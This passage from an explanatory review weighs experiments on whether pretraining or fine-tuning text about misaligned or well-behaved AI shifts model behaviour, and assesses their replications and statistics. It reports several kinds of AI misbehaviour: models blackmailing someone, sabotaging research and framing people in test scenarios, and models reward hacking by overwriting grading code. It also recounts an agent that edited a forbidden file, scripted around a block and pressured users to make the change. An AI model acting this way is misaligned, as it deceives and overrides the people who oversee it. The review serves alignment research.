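Some of the gap may come from the models' tendency to choose an option because of its position, which was strongest in the unfiltered model. The team presented each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, and a weaker bias would pull scores towards 50%. For most prompts, however, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A bias at the edge of that range would raise a true rate of 31% to about 35%, which leaves 10 of the 14 points unexplained.

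A more serious problem is that the filter removed far more than stories about hostile machines. The team wanted to catch all 230 documents that it had labelled by hand as showing intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people, and it accepted many false alarms to do so. The blocklist flagged any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that mentioned a robot or an AI and also contained a word such as "dangerous" or "kills". The filter removed, for example, a report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

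The experiment therefore suggests that removing nearly all discussion of AI reduces misalignment, but it can't show that negative portrayals were responsible. To test that, a laboratory could remove the negative portrayals from one model's training data and an equal amount of neutral writing about AI from another's.

The evidence for this claim is suggestive but thin, because it rests on one unfiltered model and one filtered model, which the team trained separately from the start. Filtering added little once the models had been trained on positive documents. With positive text throughout training, the misalignment rate was 4% on filtered data and 9% on unfiltered data. With positive text only at the end of training, the unfiltered model did slightly better. Tice and colleagues concluded that the small gains did not justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful data.

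### Added text about misaligned AI

The main comparison only weakly supports the claim that negative text does harm. The rate rose by 6 points on the Article questions and by less than 1 point on the Textbook questions.

Much better evidence comes from extra models that received the synthetic documents late in training. One pair received them only during midtraining. For another pair, the team trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Negative text raised the Article rate from 45% to 67% when added in midtraining and to 74% when added at the end. The Textbook rates rose to 60% and 68%, respectively. These models clearly preferred the misaligned option rather than just guessing.

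The late-stage models also provide a better comparison. They started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered baseline, so differences in starting weights or in the order of the pretraining data can't explain the gap. At the end of training, half a billion tokens of negative text produced a rate of 74%, while a similar amount of positive text produced a rate of 1%. Chance variation can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

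The model with negative text throughout training scored only 51%, which is puzzling because it was trained on about ten times as much of that text. Its misalignment rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup that would explain the drop. Recent text may affect the model more than older text. A second run of the same arm would show whether the drop happens again.

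An earlier experiment found a similar effect with reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task while violating the intent of the request. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reported preliminary work at Anthropic on models that had already finished pretraining. A language model wrote one set of documents from a fictional world where Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and another from a world where it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it. The first set had about 150 million tokens and the second about 92 million, and each model was trained on its set three times.

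The team then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat. One task asked for a persuasive phone review, and a model counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. In the largest model, the reward-hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on those that said it doesn't. In a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku family, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% after the second.

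Hu and colleagues also examined the notes that models wrote before answering. In the largest model, the share containing reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after it was trained on the documents about cheating. The most blatant form of cheating, in which a model overwrites the code that grades its work, stayed very rare. The Haiku model attempted it in 0.09% of cases after training on those documents, compared with 0.02% without them.

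Both sets of documents used words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates, so the difference between the two models must come mainly from what the documents claimed about Claude rather than from exposure to the topic. Tice and colleagues' filter comparison has no such control.

The results had exceptions. The second-largest model did not reward hack more after reading that Claude cheats, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. The smallest model did not reward hack less after reading that Claude never cheats, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task. The error bars are 68% intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals.

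Together, the two experiments are good evidence that concentrated negative text can make a model behave worse. But in both, the strongest effects came from large batches of documents about one kind of behaviour, placed near the end of training. Hu and colleagues warn that this made the claims in the documents unusually prominent. In ordinary web text, stories about AI are scattered among billions of pages on other subjects.

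### Added text about well-behaved AI

The evidence is strongest for positive text, which reduced the Article rate from 45% to 9% and the Textbook rate from 40% to 6%. It worked at every stage where Tice and colleagues added it. General ability fell modestly, by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven standard tests.

The effect may be fairly narrow. On personality tests, base models trained on the positive documents scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but ordinary traits such as extraversion hardly changed. Adding fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding the scenario documents. The team suggests that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because a model with 6.9 billion parameters can't apply a lesson from gentle fiction to a high-stakes dilemma. The scenario documents also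 resembled the test questions more closely, which the team says may be the main reason they worked better.

Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on their stories about well-behaved AI before training them on chat transcripts, and compared them with models trained on the transcripts without the stories. They tested the models in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. About 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not written to match these scenarios. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

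The two teams used different models, stories and tests, so comparing their results can't show why fiction worked for one and not the other. Anthropic's stories were also unusual in that many described the character's thoughts and feelings as it made a decision, and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the earlier documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

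### What is left after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, first on about 2.1 million sample conversations and then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. The table gives misalignment rates on the Article questions. For the middle column of figures, the prompt told the model it was an AI assistant. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

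| Training data | Before post-training | After, as "an AI assistant" | After, with the fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered web text | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative text throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative text in midtraining | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Negative text at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Positive text throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Positive text in midtraining | 6% | 20% | 14% |
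| Positive text at the end | 1% | 14% | 9% |

The benefit of positive text clearly survived post-training, which raised the misalignment rate of these models a little but left it far below that of the unfiltered model. The benefit of filtering became smaller and depended on the prompt. The gap was 10 points under one prompt, 6 under another, and only 4 when the prompt did not mention AI.

The results for negative text (stories of misaligned AI) conflict. Models trained on it late in training stayed 6 to 9 points above the unfiltered model, which was trained on none of the added stories. The model trained on it throughout ended up well below the unfiltered model, at 27% compared with 41%, which means it behaved better on this measure. It also scored lower on the Textbook questions, at 19% compared with 39%.

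A model that has learned a lot about misbehaviour may more easily learn what to avoid. Or that one training run, which had already behaved oddly during midtraining, may have been unusual. A single run isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The team writes in its summary that the effects weaken but persist after post-training, which is accurate for positive text but not for the main negative arm.

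OLMo 3, another developer's openly available model of similar size, had a misalignment rate of 14% with the "AI assistant" prompt, close to the 12% of the model trained with positive text throughout. This suggests that a developer may be able to reach a similar rate without adding positive text. The comparison isn't controlled, however. The team borrowed its post-training method from OLMo 3 but left out the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and the two models also had different pretraining data.

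The team then trained the finished models further on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions to see whether any hidden tendencies would return. The misalignment rates barely changed. In an earlier draft, Tice and colleagues had reported that the unfiltered and negative-text models returned to their old rates after a shorter version of this test. Positive text did not protect models against later harmful training. When the team trained its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all of them became broadly misaligned.

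Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed the worst effects of their documents. Attempts to overwrite the grading code fell to roughly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared in nearly every version. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance. The effects were weakest after training on sample conversations and somewhat stronger after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues expected that using both in sequence, as companies normally do, would remove more of the effect.

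One of their extra experiments suggests that an effect can persist after it stops being visible. After some post-training, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded both cheating and honest solutions. Every model began to cheat more, but those that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others. The AI Futures Project is less worried by this work, because the effects appeared only when the documents were very prominent and little further post-training followed.

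Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit of positive documents lasts through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and trained all four on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. All improved, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded good behaviour, so the experiment can't show what would happen after long training on tasks that reward only success. OpenAI ran an experiment closer to that case, using Tice and colleagues' documents, and found that the effects faded as the tests became less like the original questions.

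There is therefore good evidence that the effects of positive text survive light post-training in small models. Whether the effects of negative text survive depends on when the text appears in training. Filtering makes only a small difference after post-training.

### Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail?

Anthropic has gone further than these experiments and named a cause for one real case of misbehaviour, Claude's blackmail attempts. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". The post accompanied research by Kutasov and colleagues, and many readers assumed the research had proved this claim.

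The first of the argument's three steps is that post-training did not create the behaviour. The longer technical account considers whether post-training could have done so through faulty training in how to behave, or as a side effect of training in skills such as coding. The team ran a smaller version of Claude's post-training, focused on alignment data, and the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off. The rate should have risen if the alignment data had been teaching the model to blackmail people, so this is good evidence against faulty behavioural training. It provides little evidence about training in skills, because the smaller version did not focus on that.

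The second step is that the behaviour came from pretraining. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues argue that the model therefore fell back on its pretraining when it had to run an email account. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

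The renaming test supports the idea that safety training had become tied to the Claude character and protected the model less when it played someone else. It doesn't show where the model's expectations about that other character came from. Without any new training, researchers could help answer this by describing the character as a human employee who is about to lose his job. If the model blackmailed people just as often in that role, stories about evil AI would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

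The third step is the claim that text about evil AI was the source, and here the evidence is weakest. It consists mainly of the finding that positive stories reduce blackmail. Critics soon objected that a remedy can work without revealing the cause. They offered two other explanations that fit the same results:

- The model may have learned blackmail from stories about people. The test scenario practically hands it the plot, since the emails reveal both the threat and the affair that could be used to stop it.
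- Reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive towards power, and its general knowledge may have told it that blackmail would help.

In either case, a large number of stories about a principled AI could have outweighed the original tendency. All three explanations predict that positive stories will help, so the success of those stories isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

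The critics also pointed out that stories were not the most effective remedy. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples closely modelled on the test. Both brought the average rate of bad behaviour on the three scenarios down to about 1%. Training on examples in which the model resisted temptation had reduced it only from 22% to 15%, but adding an explanation of the model's values to such examples reduced it to about 3%. Learning reasons for good behaviour seems to matter a great deal, and this has no obvious connection to where the bad behaviour came from.

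Anthropic's defenders replied that the best remedy need not resemble the cause, since advice could influence a model more than fiction does even if fiction started the problem. They also argued that the story experiments are relevant because they show that documents like those in pretraining can change what a model does in these scenarios, and that the change can last through later training. That makes the company's explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

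The research supports a role for pretraining, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that nobody had tested the specific claim about evil AI. To test it directly, researchers could remove stories about hostile AI from one model's pretraining data and stories about human blackmailers from another's, give both models the same post-training, and run the blackmail scenario on each. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the nearest equivalent so far, but its data was filtered much more broadly and it was too small for tests that involve tools and long tasks.

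Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods grew out of Anthropic's own training systems, tests and constitution. They expect that other developers may get different results, perhaps because of details the team did not think to write down, and they list replication in other laboratories among the work still needed.

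## What happened when other laboratories tested the idea?

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and procedure, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with new materials. The 2016 ego-depletion report was a direct replication because its laboratories copied one published experiment as closely as they could. If a direct replication fails, the original result may have depended on chance or on an unrecorded detail. If a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the idea can argue that the new materials tested it poorly, but a successful one shows that the effect doesn't depend on one team's documents.

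A second laboratory can replicate a language-model experiment by testing the original trained model again, training a new model with the original recipe, using the original documents with a different model, or writing new documents. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and tests, so other teams could do any of these. None of the follow-up studies described here retrained the original models. One reused the documents in a different model, and the others used new text.

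### OpenAI's test with the original documents

In March 2026, OpenAI ran the test that came closest to a direct replication. Its researchers started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the original positive documents and another on 230,000 of the negative ones, about 340 million tokens per set. A third copy skipped this stage.

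All three copies then had the same reasoning post-training. They were trained on sample answers, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models ended up with about the same general ability, so ability can't explain differences in their behaviour.

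On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on positive documents behaved best and the one trained on negative documents behaved worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the Textbook questions. But all three models chose the aligned action far more often than the original models had, which left less misbehaviour for the positive documents to remove.

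The researchers then ran seven chat tests, which measured, among other things, whether the models followed OpenAI's published rules, deceived people in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, or blackmailed someone who planned to replace them. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on positive documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on negative documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

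In the agentic tests, models could secretly break rules while carrying out tasks. Some tests were coding problems with no honest solution, so any model that passed must have cheated. The model trained on positive documents behaved best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI presented these as early negative results. They make it unlikely that this recipe has a large effect on realistic tasks. The researchers trained only one model per arm, however, so they could have missed a modest effect.

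### Does the topic matter more than the portrayal?

On every chat test, both models trained on the documents scored at least as well as the model trained without them. This would be surprising if models imitate the AI characters in their training data, because the negative documents should have made behaviour worse.

OpenAI suggests that the topic may matter more than the portrayal. Under this salience hypothesis, documents with either portrayal make alignment failures more prominent in what the model has learned. A model that has already learned what deception or sabotage looks like may then learn to avoid it more quickly during reinforcement learning.

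One of Tice and colleagues' results fits this idea: their model with negative text throughout training misbehaved less after post-training than the model with no added text. But the models that received negative text late in training, which are closer to OpenAI's design, misbehaved more. And whenever the team compared positive and negative text added at the same stage, the positive text led to better behaviour. Salience might therefore add to the effect of the portrayals, but it can't fully explain the original results on its own.

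OpenAI also notes that the documents may have made its models better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well without being better aligned. An extra experimental arm could help separate these explanations by training models on text that discusses AI safety without showing an AI behave well or badly.

### What differed from the original study

The table compares OpenAI's design with the versions of the original experiment that added documents late in training.

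| Feature | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Amount of added text | About 500 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Mixing with other text | Documents made up 1% of midtraining, or half of a short final stage | Documents only |
| Post-training | Conversations and pairs of answers, with some safety examples | Sample answers and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety examples |
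| Written reasoning before answering | Not part of the training | Yes |

Of these differences, the lack of mixing probably doesn't explain the smaller gaps, because training on the documents alone should have made their effect stronger. The amount of text might explain them, and OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too little for its model. Post-training could also explain them, because scores on six of the seven chat tests improved during reinforcement learning.

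The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On the questions both teams used, the documents shifted behaviour in the same direction in both studies. Tice and colleagues never ran realistic agentic tests, so OpenAI's null results on those tests limit how far the original finding extends but don't contradict it.

### A new test with invented AI clerks

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a conceptual replication with larger models. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents portrays clerks who follow the Charter, a list of rules that favours qualified crews with the fewest recent voyages and never mentions cost. The other set, called Coin, portrays clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

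Neither motive is misaligned in the usual sense, but the experiment addresses the same basic question of whether a model that reads about how AI systems behave adopts their motives. An invented world makes this easier to answer because these clerks can't have appeared in the model's original training data.

The main experiments used models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of documents, mixed half and half with ordinary text. After some general training on conversations, the team fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples of the task in which the Charter and Coin motives led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

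Training the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents had a very strong effect. The model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A control model trained on neither set followed the Charter 37% of the time.

The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples in which the clerk broke the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised it only to 17%.

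The documents were stronger than the figure of 2% suggests. The other 98% of examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 new examples distinguished between them, and those all favoured the same one. The control model's Charter-following also dropped, from 37% to 5%.

The documents about Coin had a more lasting effect. When the team added 164 examples that favoured the Charter, the Coin-trained model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. That model followed the Charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control model. Baines and colleagues write that the examples reversed the preference in both directions, but these figures show a reversal only for the Charter-trained model. One possible reason for the difference is that choosing the cheapest option was already familiar from ordinary text.

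### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they hope a model will apply what it has read to new ones. Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven Charter rules that can decide which crew is chosen. They fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the Charter but depended on only five of these rules, then tested the models on the other two. In the largest model, the documents raised correct use of those two rules from 19% to 53%. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

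Much of the effect came from worked examples in the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the usual mix of documents raised Charter-following from 22% to 65% when fine-tuning was consistent with both motives. When every document described the rules without working through a case, the rate reached only 37%. If the same holds for misaligned behaviour, an essay warning that AI might deceive people could have less influence than a story in which an AI does so.

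The effect also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. With another model, the team used reinforcement learning on the same task instead of the worked answers, and had the model answer without written reasoning. The Charter documents then raised Charter-following by only 8 percentage points over the control, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

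The models also kept referring to the Charter after they stopped following it. In the largest model, answers showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about as often whether or not fine-tuning included the 164 conflicting examples. A test that relied on interviewing the model would have missed the change in behaviour.

### A close replication of a related method

Baines and colleagues also repeated experiments on Model Spec midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. In this method, a model is trained on documents about the values behind a developer's rules, then fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. This part of the work was much closer to direct replication. Li's team had released models already trained on the original documents, but the replicators had to reconstruct the training code and some of the data.

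The researchers first tested a released model and found that it misbehaved in 3% of agentic scenarios, close to the 5% in the original paper. Their own retrained version misbehaved in 6%. The main result therefore replicated well.

A second result did not replicate. Li's team had reported that the method made models fairly resistant to fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. In the replication, replacing just 2% of the good examples with bad ones raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31% of scenarios. The documents still helped at that level, since a model without them misbehaved in 65% of scenarios. When 20% of the examples were replaced, misbehaviour reached 67%, about the same as in a model that had never had this training.

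Baines and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the model's starting rate of misbehavior. The original graph showed a rate of about 50% before any bad examples were added, but the same paper gave 5% elsewhere. The higher starting rate left little room for an increase, which made the model look more resistant than it was. Testing the released model made this inconsistency easy to spot.

Another experiment showed how much results can vary between models. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The team then fine-tuned models to favour cream cheese and checked whether they also came to favour cheap products or America in general. To see whether the documents changed what a model learned from fine-tuning, they calculated:

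interaction = (documents and fine-tuning − fine-tuning alone) − (documents alone − neither)

A positive value means that the documents had more effect when fine-tuning followed them. Across six models and two kinds of document, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five showed no clear effect. A Llama model had the largest value for America (0.16) and a Mistral model had the largest for affordability (0.20), but neither showed a clear effect for the other kind of document. A laboratory that tested only one model and one set of documents could easily have reported either a strong effect or no clear effect.

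### Smaller conceptual replications

Other teams tested whether training on documents could give a model different values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents claiming that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The original comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

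In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Jiao and colleagues added a different kind of text, short moral reflections in an assistant's voice, to 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After post-training, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 63% less often than with a comparison model. But the benefit vanished when post-training used a different marker for the start of the assistant's turn, apparently because the model had linked the values to the original marker. These were early results, and the team has since published a longer paper with larger models.

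The story experiment, which used material from Hyperstition, a project that generates fiction for training AI, was less encouraging. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 stories, about 346 million tokens, in which beings identified by a special symbol always behave well towards people, then told the model that it was one of these beings. It misbehaved less than the unfiltered model, but much more than models trained on the shorter scenario documents. Even this modest improvement is hard to interpret because the team had also filtered ordinary AI text out of the model's data, and filtering alone had reduced misalignment in the main experiment.

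Positive results can also depend on the model's size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. This reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The researchers suspect the method is sensitive to training settings. Because it was unreliable at both a smaller and a larger size, the results don't support a simple rule that bigger models respond more or less strongly.

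Some of these teams shared researchers, so they were not all independent. Kyle O'Brien also worked on the original study, and Tomek Korbak, first author on OpenAI's post, also co-wrote the paper on marked contexts. Shared researchers can help a team reproduce a method accurately, but they may also pass on the same assumptions.

### Does post-training outweigh pretraining?

The AI Futures Project argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. If so, the effects of pretraining documents should usually fade. The group has in mind post-training in which developers reward either answers that reflect the values they want or success at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

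As an example of training in values, the group points to Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about.

The group expects training on tasks to produce a drive for success, and it gives an example from the company Replit. Replit told an AI agent not to edit an important file, but the agent edited it anyway. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change for it.

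OpenAI's experiment supports part of this argument. On tests other than the original questions, reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did. But the AI Futures Project expects training on tasks such as mathematics and coding to encourage power-seeking, and after this kind of training, scores improved on every chat test except the blackmail test. This result counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because longer training on harder tasks might have a different effect.

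The Charter experiment also supports the argument, since 164 examples largely overrode a huge number of documents, but it provides a strong counterexample too. When the fine-tuning was consistent with both motives, the largest model followed the Charter 90% of the time after training on documents about it and only 5% of the time after training on documents about Coin. The fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so the documents must have made the difference.

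Anthropic's work suggests the same thing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged.

Anthropic has also described how both pretraining and post-training could matter. According to its persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many real and fictional characters, including the AI assistant. On this view, post-training can strongly influence which character the model plays, but the model still relies on what it learned about that character in pretraining. Claude's usual good behaviour fits this account and the AI Futures Project's equally well. The two accounts would be easier to tell apart in situations that post-training did not cover.

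Most of these results fit a pattern in which documents matter most when later training leaves a choice open and least when it contradicts them. This pattern doesn't explain why Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents lost their advantage after training on unrelated material, while Tice and colleagues' positive documents still had a large effect after two million conversations. It also doesn't explain why the documents had little effect on OpenAI's agentic tests, since OpenAI's reasoning tasks did not contradict them.

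### Why more separate studies may not settle the disagreement

OpenAI's study differed from the original in at least the five ways listed in the table. Even with only two settings for each, there would be 32 combinations, and the two studies tested two of them. Another laboratory using its own model, documents and post-training would add only one more combination.

A small detail could also change the result without anyone suspecting it. Minder and colleagues found that changing one marker removed the benefit of their text. They discovered this only because they kept the pretrained model fixed and varied the post-training. The same approach could help explain OpenAI's result. One laboratory could give the original 6.9-billion-parameter models OpenAI's reasoning training, while another gave OpenAI's model the original post-training. If the gap between positive and negative documents shrank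 only with reasoning training, in both models, post-training would be the likely cause. If the gap stayed large in the smaller model and small in the larger one whatever the post-training, the models themselves would be the more likely cause.

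## Did emergent misalignment hold up across many models?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

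Emergent misalignment held up across many models, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than the first headline figure suggested. Several teams have repeated the experiment because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Emergent misalignment is a different claim from self-fulfilling misalignment. Its training examples show an assistant doing something bad, but they don't describe how AI systems behave, and the model is trained on them after post-training instead of during pretraining. Replicating one effect is therefore not evidence for the other.

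### Eight chosen questions and 48 preregistered ones

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions behind the headline figure, and about 6% of the time on another 48 questions that Betley's team had preregistered. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) both report this gap. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original team picked the eight questions afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". Picking questions that way inflates the rate, but the 6% rate on the preregistered questions suggests that selection did not create the whole effect.

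Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with both sets of questions. On the original eight questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. The effect clearly replicated, but the rate was little more than a third of the original.

The secure-code model's average alignment score was 11.7 percentage points higher than the insecure-code model's on the eight questions and 6.5 points higher on the 48. The gap narrowed because the secure-code model scored 95.7% on the eight but 89.9% on the 48, while the insecure-code model scored almost the same on both (84.1% and 83.4%). Two of the eight questions, one asking for the model's wish and the other asking what it would do as ruler of the world, produced about 60% of the total difference on that set. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,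 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used other models and training data and found that the original questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers.

The scoring method also affects the measured rate of misalignment. In most of these tests, another language model acts as a judge and rates each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. Nadaf noticed that one judge used only about ten different scores, so a small change in the threshold can reclassify many answers. Part of the drop from 20% to 7.5% could therefore come from the scoring.

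### Why the experiment needs a second model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour and similar themes. A 6% rate after training on insecure code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the same model's rate after harmless training.

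Schreiber and Goldstein therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and calculated:

effect = average alignment score of the secure copy − average alignment score of the insecure copy

A positive effect means that training on insecure code did more harm than training on secure code. If both do the same harm, the effect is zero. For example, two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 were asked to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

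Betley's team also used a closer control, in which the user asked for the same flawed code for a security course. This largely removed the misalignment in GPT-4o. Nadaf tried the same comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose to between 1.8% and 5.2% after training on insecure code, and to between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the security-course version. Without the second result, the first would have looked like a successful replication.

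### What happens when researchers count significant results

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 openly available models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They ran the comparison with two seeds for all but one model. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, on subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10.

Schreiber and Goldstein called an effect consistent if it was statistically significant (p < 0.05) with both seeds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Only two of the 12 models met this standard. The table shows those two, the three they called inconsistent, and one of the models they classed as showing no effect.

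| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent | +1.5 |
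| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect | 0.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the "consistent" label because one p-value was 0.051, but its two results don't really conflict. The first p-value implies a standard error of about 0.51, and if the second result was about as precise, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 14% of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that two runs of an identical experiment can easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, because the estimates are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

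The average effect across the two Llama-3.1-70B runs is +1.5 points. Two runs are too few to estimate reliably how much results vary between seeds, but the 11 models with two seeds can be pooled if they all vary by a similar amount. This gives a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.53 points and a 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1-70B from 0.7 to 2.4. The interval may be too narrow, because models with larger effects seem to vary more. Estimating the standard deviation from only the first five models in the table widens the interval to 0.3–2.7, which is still above zero, so the effect in this model is probably real.

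The labels are also a misleading guide to effect size. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base were labelled "inconsistent", but their average effects were larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which passed. Its scores were less noisy, so a smaller difference was enough for significance.

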